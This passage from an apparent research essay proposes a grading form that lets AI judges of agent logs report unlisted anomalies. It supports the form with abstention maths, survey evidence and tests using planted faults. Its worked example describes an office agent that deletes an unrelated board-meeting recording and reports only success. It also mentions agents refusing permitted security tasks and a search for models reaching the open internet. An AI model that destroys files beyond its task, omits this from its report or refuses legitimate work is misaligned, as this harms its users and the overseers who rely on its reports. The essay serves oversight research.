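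TrajAD could also have learned to spot a change in writing style instead of the fault. In the synthetic data, a language model wrote the part of each faulty run that follows the inserted error, so the style may change at exactly the step that TrajAD has to find. People reviewed 500 samples and agreed with the labels about 95% of the time, but this doesn't rule out such a shortcut. A test on faults that agents made themselves would show whether the detector relies on it.

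### Comparing one month with the next

Groups taken from the records are hard to compare over time. Suppose that in March a developer finds 40 runs out of 1,000 in a group called "orders without confirmation". In April, the records are grouped again, and the new groups include "skips confirmation" with 25 runs and "misreads a hesitant reply" with 20. The developer can't tell whether the agent got worse, because the groups are divided differently in each month.

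Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system at the security company Rival that keeps separate version numbers for the records and the list of groups. A published list never changes, and any revision becomes a new version. The developer can therefore sort March's runs into April's groups and compare the two months fairly. Sorting April's runs into March's groups also gives comparable counts, but Dar warns that an old list can misrepresent new behaviour.

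A list of faults drawn from the records becomes a closed label set once later judges have to use it. Barke and colleagues read runs without a list, then settled on a fixed set of nine causes of failure. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives failure codes from agents' logs, then requires later readers to report failures using only those codes.

The sorting method determines whether new behaviour can stay off the list. In its simplest mode, Taxi assigns each new step to the nearest group, however far away that is. Its other methods can leave a step unassigned or label it "none of these". *ProbeAgent* (2026) lets a new failure match several descriptions or none. Before accepting a description, it has a model check that the description fits every failure in its group and excludes similar failures outside it. If the check fails, the group stays unresolved. If the share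 of unassigned failures rose from 2% to 10%, a developer would have good reason to revise the list.

### The people who still have to read

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators now do this work. Its authors come from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluator METR and several other organisations. They recommend that people read some logs before building an automatic judge, and say researchers are often tempted to rush or skip this reading. Good places to look include successes that took suspiciously few steps and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

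Their worked example begins with unexpectedly low scores on cybersecurity tasks. The researchers read logs and found that agents were refusing steps they considered too dangerous. A keyword search missed many refusals, so the researchers wrote four labels for a model to apply: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical. While checking the results, they noticed agents calling tasks unsolvable and giving up, and added this behaviour to "indirect refusal".

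That decision forced an unexpected observation into an existing label. An agent that honestly reported that broken software had made its task impossible would count as refusing. Dubois and colleagues recommend an "other" category elsewhere in the guide, but their finished judge doesn't have one. Before they widened the definition, the judge had matched the researcher's labels 99.0% of the time, but, as with AgentRx's causes, high agreement doesn't show that a list is complete.

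Finding rare behaviour by hand is slow because it requires reading many runs. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. A person would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 1,000. At 20 minutes per run, the speed of Barke and colleagues' fastest annotators, that would take about 1,000 hours. The case study in the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 logs, and the institute notes that many of its logs are equivalent to dozens of pages.

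Using models to read everything can also be too expensive, which Dar considers to be the case for companies with very large numbers of runs. Taxi therefore computes embeddings directly from the raw steps and, in its simplest mode, uses a language model only to name the groups from small samples. This saves money but does without the summaries that made Hodoscope's search so much faster.

AI companies can run far larger searches, though these often begin with a known problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, Anthropic looked for models that had reached the open internet and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. People would need about three million hours to read those at 20 minutes each, and Anthropic used its own models to help work out what had happened.

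## Designing a grading form that can report an anomaly

Developers who grade thousands of episodes need answers they can count, so they will probably keep giving judges a form. A form can list labels for ordinary events and still let the judge report events that fit none of them. The form proposed here has seven fields, which the judge fills in order. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but research supports some of its parts.

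| Field | What the judge may enter | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What happened, in plain words, before choosing any label | Researchers have used similar fields, but haven't measured the effect on reports of anomalies |
| Timeline | Parts of the episode with their start and end, each with no label, one label or several | Tests on ambiguous items support allowing several labels; the rest is a proposal |
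| Do the labels fit? | "All events", "some events" or "no events" | Tests with missing answers support a visible escape option; the wording is a proposal |
| Unlisted events | Each event that no label covers, and any harm it may have caused | A pilot study with an AI judge |
| Evidence | A line number or time, with a short quotation, for each claim | Researchers have used it, without measuring its effect |
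| Task result | "Completed", "not completed" or "can't tell" | Proposal |
| Review | "Not needed", "routine" or "urgent", with a reason | Proposal |

### An office agent deletes a file

Suppose a manager asks an agent to combine three monthly expense spreadsheets into a quarterly report, save it on a shared drive and email it back. The drive is full, so the agent deletes a recording of a board meeting to make room. It then saves the report, emails it and writes only that the report is ready. The log has 48 lines. The closed form has four stages, and each must appear exactly once, in order and without gaps.

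| Field | Closed form | Proposed form |
|---|---|---|
| Description | No such field | The agent combined the spreadsheets but couldn't save the report because the drive was full. It deleted board_meeting.mp4, saved the report and emailed it without mentioning the deletion. |
| Timeline | Open spreadsheets, 1–12; combine figures, 13–30; save report, 31–41; send report, 42–48 | Open spreadsheets, 1–12; combine figures, 13–30; save report, 31–34; no label, 35–37; save report, 38–41; send report, 42–48 |
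| Do the labels fit? | No such field | Some events |
| Unlisted events | No such field | Deleted a file unrelated to the task; the loss may be permanent |
| Evidence | No such field | Line 36, the command that deletes board_meeting.mp4; line 2, the request, which doesn't mention that file |
| Task result | Pass | Completed |
| Review | No such field | Urgent: find out whether anyone can restore the file |

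Both answers correctly report that the agent completed its task. The closed answer isn't clearly wrong about lines 35 to 37, because the agent deleted the file to save the report. But a developer who saw only that answer would have no reason to open the log.

The proposed form helps only if the judge notices the deletion and recognizes it as a problem. A judge that already knows the task succeeded may look less carefully. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) guards against this by withholding the outcome of successful runs from its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, so that the judge can't take success as a sign that nothing went wrong. For unsuccessful runs, the judge is told which tests failed.

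### What the fields are for

The description comes first so that the list of labels has less influence on what the judge writes. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) used a similar approach to build a list of failures. Its judge gave a short explanation, the relevant parts of the record and a label, in its own words, for the cause of failure. A model then merged 238 of these labels into 12 categories. The researchers limited the number of categories partly to avoid a long tail of labels that each applied to one run. That makes the categories easier to count, but a rare accident may well need its own label, so developers should keep the original descriptions.

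Any stage in the timeline may be missing, repeated or out of order. An entry without a label means the judge looked at that part of the episode and found no suitable label, while a gap means only that it reported nothing there. If a training method needs a label for every moment, software can fill the gaps in a copy of the timeline and leave the judge's answer unchanged.

Some direct evidence supports including a field for unlisted events. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read failed runs by teams of agents and fill in a detailed form, mostly with fixed terms. In a pilot on 20 runs, Claude reported 14 points where those terms didn't fit, such as a run with a correct final answer but a faulty process. The researchers then revised the form to cover them. So an AI judge can notice gaps in a form and report them if the form has a place for them,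 although nobody counted the gaps it missed.

One field added after the pilot records faults in the software that runs the agents. In many runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the software then printed a final answer that no agent wrote. A text search found this crash in 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the dataset, and 25 of them ended with such an answer. Human annotators labeled an agent as responsible for every run in the dataset, and in 21 of those 25 runs they chose an agent other than the lead agent. Some of those agents may well have made serious mistakes earlier, but the labels could not record where the final answer came from.

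Wang and colleagues also required the judge to give a step or line number wherever it located an event. In the proposed form, software could check that the quoted words appear on the cited line. This would catch invented quotations but not real ones that the judge misunderstood.

The form records the task result separately from unlisted events, so that damage is still visible when the task succeeds. Mazaheri and Mazaheri similarly gave the consequence of a mistake its own field.

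Finally, if an episode contains an unlisted event, software should send it to a person, whatever the judge enters under "review". The judge could raise the episode's priority but not remove it from the queue. Until someone reviews it, the episode would count as "awaiting review", not as a pass. Without this rule, the reports could be ignored, as the gate ignored the ordering agent's bug notes.

### Building the form with existing software

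Developers can already enforce a schema like this. According to OpenAI's Structured Outputs guide, the model writes fields in the order the schema lists them, so the description can come first. A developer can also let a required field be "null", which in effect leaves it empty.

Safety refusals already have a separate field, which is a precedent for reporting something outside the ordinary form. For input that doesn't fit the schema, the guide suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence, but the schema must allow that answer. If a field accepts only the four stage names, the software will block "no label fits" even when the prompt tells the model to write it.

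Software can also change or drop a judge's report after the judge has written it. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which uses models to label personal data in web traffic, replaces any unlisted label with the most similar permitted one if the two are similar enough, and otherwise rejects it. This works well for a misspelled label such as "e-mail adress". But if a form lists "saved file" and not "deleted file", the same software might change "deleted file" to "saved file". *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a judge to check whether answers are correct, and leaves an item out of the accuracy figure if the judge replies with anything except "correct" or "incorrect". In either case, developers should keep the judge's raw answers and count how many the software changed or dropped.

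### Doubt between labels and events without one

A judge may also want to abstain because it can't decide between two listed labels. For example, line 42 of the office log might show the agent attaching the report to a draft email, which could belong to "save report" or "send report". C. K. Chow worked out when abstaining is worthwhile in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give the rule in a simple form. A wrong label costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and abstaining costs c, which is less than 0.5. If the most likely label has probability p, choosing it costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

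$$1 - p > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1 - c$$

With c at 0.2, the judge should abstain whenever p is below 0.8. If it gives "save report" 0.55 and "send report" 0.45, a person should decide.

The rule works here because one of the two labels must be right. It works badly for the deletion if the judge's probabilities cover only the four stages, because they then sum to one even when no stage fits. Let q be the probability that no label fits, and let p be the top label's probability if one does. The top label is then right with probability (1 − q)p, and the judge should abstain when

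$$(1 - q)\,p < 1 - c$$

Suppose the judge is 95% sure that no stage describes the deletion, so q is 0.05, but considers "save report" much the closest, so p is 0.97. If the judge applies Chow's rule to p alone, it accepts the label because 0.97 is above the 0.8 threshold. Including q lowers the label's chance of being right to 0.05 × 0.97, or about 0.05, so the judge abstains. Asking "Do the labels fit?" gives a rough indication of q.

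Research on classifiers gives some support for asking separately whether the labels fit. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems in which one component screens each input before another classifies it. The screening component typically detects only novel inputs, while detecting ambiguous ones requires a component with access to the classifier's output. A developer could similarly have one model check whether the labels fit and another choose among them. However, a novelty detector flags inputs unlike its training data, and deleting a file is a very familiar action. The deletion is an anomaly here only because the manager didn't ask for it, so the judge has to compare the action with the request.

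A single value of c is also too simple, because missing a deleted file is much worse than confusing two stages. If a review counts as a loss of 1 and a missed anomaly as a loss of M, a review is worthwhile whenever qM is greater than 1. When M is 100, that means reviewing any episode with more than a 1% chance of containing an anomaly.

### What surveys show about "don't know"

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem in people. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported eight policies. They told everyone beforehand that skipping questions was allowed, and they also gave half the respondents a "don't know" option. The half without that option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. The other half skipped or chose "don't know" 2,868 times (15%).

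This is good evidence that an escape option should appear in the list of answers, not only in the instructions. The models in the video tests also declined somewhat more often when "None of the above" was a listed option. One survey respondent who had answered "don't know" about the estate tax was then asked the same question without that option, and told the researchers to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

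The objection is that people may choose "don't know" to save effort. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, a 2002 paper by Krosnick and colleagues, found in nine experiments across three household surveys that the option most attracted people with the least education. Elkjær and Wlezien found a similar pattern with political knowledge. The option raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among the least informed respondents and by about 10 among the best informed. But people who know little about a policy are also more likely to have no opinion on it, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were avoiding work.

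Requiring a little extra effort may discourage careless use of the anomaly option. Netquest's *Considering "don't know" options for surveys* reports a 2013 study by De Leeuw and colleagues in which a message asking people to confirm their choice cut "don't know" answers from 24% to 8%. The proposed form adds a similar step by requiring the judge to describe an unlisted event and cite a line. But the drop doesn't show how many people really didn't know, so such a step may also discourage honest reports.

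### Judges that overuse the option

AI models can overuse an escape option too. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems whose answer was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. Without that option, the models solved about 66% of the problems they had declined, compared with 50% for guessing. Offering a random word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

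The same option made little difference on four-option questions about subjects such as science and medicine, where the models chose it between 0.2% and 7.4% of the time. The layout doesn't seem to explain the difference from the true-or-false problems, because giving those problems lettered answers changed little. The type of problem may matter more, since a conclusion in a logic puzzle often can't be proved either way. A judge deciding whether an agent completed its task might face similar doubt, so developers should watch how often the judge enters "can't tell".

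Ling and colleagues also found that the models chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the right answer, so the choice was still informative. In the Gemma family, the largest models overused it much less than the smaller ones.

Other judges hardly ever use the option. As with the "OTHER" label in *COCOABENCH*, the rate of use alone doesn't show whether they should use it more. To find that out, the developer needs episodes with known right answers.

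### How many reports people would have to read

Even a low rate of false reports creates a lot of work for reviewers when anomalies are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 episodes contain an anomaly, and the judge reports 80% of them, or 16. If it also reports an unlisted event in 1% of the 9,980 ordinary episodes, it adds about 100 false reports. Reviewers would then read about 116 episodes to find 16 anomalies, or about seven for each one.

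The number of false reports changes the workload far more than the number of real ones:

| False reports among ordinary episodes | Total reports | Share that are real | Review time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26 | 62% | 9 hours |
| 1% | 116 | 14% | 39 hours |
| 5% | 515 | 3% | 172 hours |

Reviewers can use their time better by starting with events that may have caused harm. For example, they would look at a deleted file before an unusual but harmless way of opening a spreadsheet.

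A small test can't show that the rate of false reports is low enough. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 correct runs by a customer-support agent, but the 95% confidence interval went up to 3.6%. At rates within that interval, 9,980 ordinary episodes could produce anywhere from zero to about 360 false reports. A developer would need about 300 correct runs without a false report to show that the rate is probably below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

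Reviewers should also read some episodes that the judge didn't report, but they would seldom find the anomalies it missed. With 4 anomalies left among 9,884 unreported episodes, a random sample of 100 would have about a 4% chance of including one.

### Keeping "other" useful and trends comparable

An "other" category can fill up with unrelated cases that nobody examines. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a model that sorted documents into six subjects and "other". The model sometimes invented a subject, and the researchers put those documents under "other". This keeps the categories tidy but discards labels such as "biology". In the proposed form, the judge describes each unlisted event, so a reviewer can search the descriptions and group similar ones.

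Someone has to do that regularly. The annotators in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), who sorted discussions about AI models, marked anything that fitted no category as "unknown". They later reviewed those cases together and either moved them to an existing category or created a new one. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) used people rather than a model to label reports of software failures, partly out of concern that a model would put new kinds of failure into generic categories. It didn't measure how often that happens, but the ordering agent's "brand voice" label shows that the concern is reasonable.

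New labels also distort trends. If reviewers add the label "deleted an unrelated file" after March and the judge uses it 15 times in April, a chart will show a jump from 0 to 15. As with Taxi's lists of groups, the developer has to apply the new label to March's episodes before comparing the two months.

It also helps to keep a few broad questions unchanged. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* lets the detailed failure codes differ between systems but fixes the broad axes, so that results remain comparable. A developer could likewise report each month how many episodes had an incomplete task, possible harm or an event that needed review, even if the detailed labels have changed.

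### Testing with planted anomalies

Developers can measure how many anomalies a judge misses by planting some in the episodes it grades. Preferably, someone other than the person who wrote the labels should plant them, because that person will tend to test for anomalies they already had in mind.

The altered episode should look natural apart from the anomaly. For the office agent, a developer could add the command that deletes the recording and rerun the log's commands in a copy of the file system. Mohammadi's test similarly changes one of the agent's actions and has the simulated support desk generate all the responses. If a language model writes the rest of the log instead, as in Liu and colleagues' dataset, the judge might notice a change of style. The judge must also not see the answer key. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) records each planted fault in a separate file, never in the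 log that the detector reads.

Each altered episode needs its original for comparison. A useful score is

$$\Delta = \text{share of altered episodes reported} - \text{share of originals reported}$$

One of Mohammadi's judges, a small Llama model, flagged 397 of 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults, but its Δ was about zero because it also flagged every correct run.

The form should score finding an anomaly separately from naming its type. Mohammadi's best single-pass judge detected 257 of 300 faults but gave 74 of those 257 the wrong type. If a judge reports the deleted recording as "overwrote a file", a reviewer will still find the problem.

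The planted anomalies must also vary, even within one type. Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to otherwise correct replies. The same judge caught a false promise of a voucher in all 8 attempts, but caught the other three sentences in only 1 of 42. A test that used only the voucher would have suggested that the judge always catches invented promises.

Even a varied test may be too easy if its faults are planted. When a model ran the support desk itself, a rule checker found that it had stopped too early in 13 of 60 episodes. A judge told to check every step flagged 6 of those 13 early stops, compared with 44 of 50 planted ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that tests with planted faults can overstate how well a judge catches real ones.

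### Relaxing one rule at a time

Researchers could also use planted anomalies to test which of the three rules causes the most misreporting. No published experiment appears to have relaxed the closed label set, the full-coverage rule and the fixed-order rule separately on the same episodes.

Mohammadi ran the closest test. A judge graded 441 runs with two schemas, one of which also had a field for the number of the faulty step. Each run got the same decision under both schemas. This suggests that a small change to a form may not matter by itself, but both schemas had the same list of faults, and the judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, not the agent's steps.

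The dropped-towel video, in which the mishap lasts from 1:18 to 1:24, illustrates what a fuller experiment might find. Each form below allows a different answer. If the label set is open, the judge may add labels in its own words, but the fixed-order rule still applies to the eight original stages.

| Rule relaxed | A valid answer that hints at the drop | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | None; the answer is "carrying", 1:10–1:30 | Nothing unusual |
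| Full coverage | Gap, 1:10–1:24; "carrying", 1:24–1:30 | Something is missing |
| Fixed order | "Carrying", 1:10–1:24; "carrying", 1:24–1:30 | The robot had to start again |
| Closed label set | "Carried the towel, then dropped it", 1:10–1:24; "carrying", 1:24–1:30 | The robot dropped the towel |
| All three | "Carrying", 1:10–1:18; "towel on the floor", 1:18–1:24; "carrying", 1:24–1:30 | The robot dropped the towel, and when |

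Opening the label set should therefore help most, but only if the judge uses labels outside the original set. Relaxing two rules together may help more than relaxing either alone, so the experiment should cover all eight combinations. The model, the episodes and the space for reasoning should stay the same, because a judge with less room to reason may miss the event for that reason alone. The researchers would count how many answers contained any sign of the anomaly and how many described what had happened.

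Testing eight forms on 200 altered episodes and their 200 originals would require 3,200 judgements. For agent logs, this would cost about $160 at five cents per judgement, which is roughly what AgentRx's basic judge costs. If the judge caught 60% of the anomalies with a given form, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so the test could detect a large effect but not a small one.

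A ninth form should keep all three rules and add one text field: "Did anything happen that the labels don't describe?" If the judge reported nearly as many anomalies in that field as it did with all three rules relaxed, developers could keep their existing labels for training and send the field's answers to reviewers.
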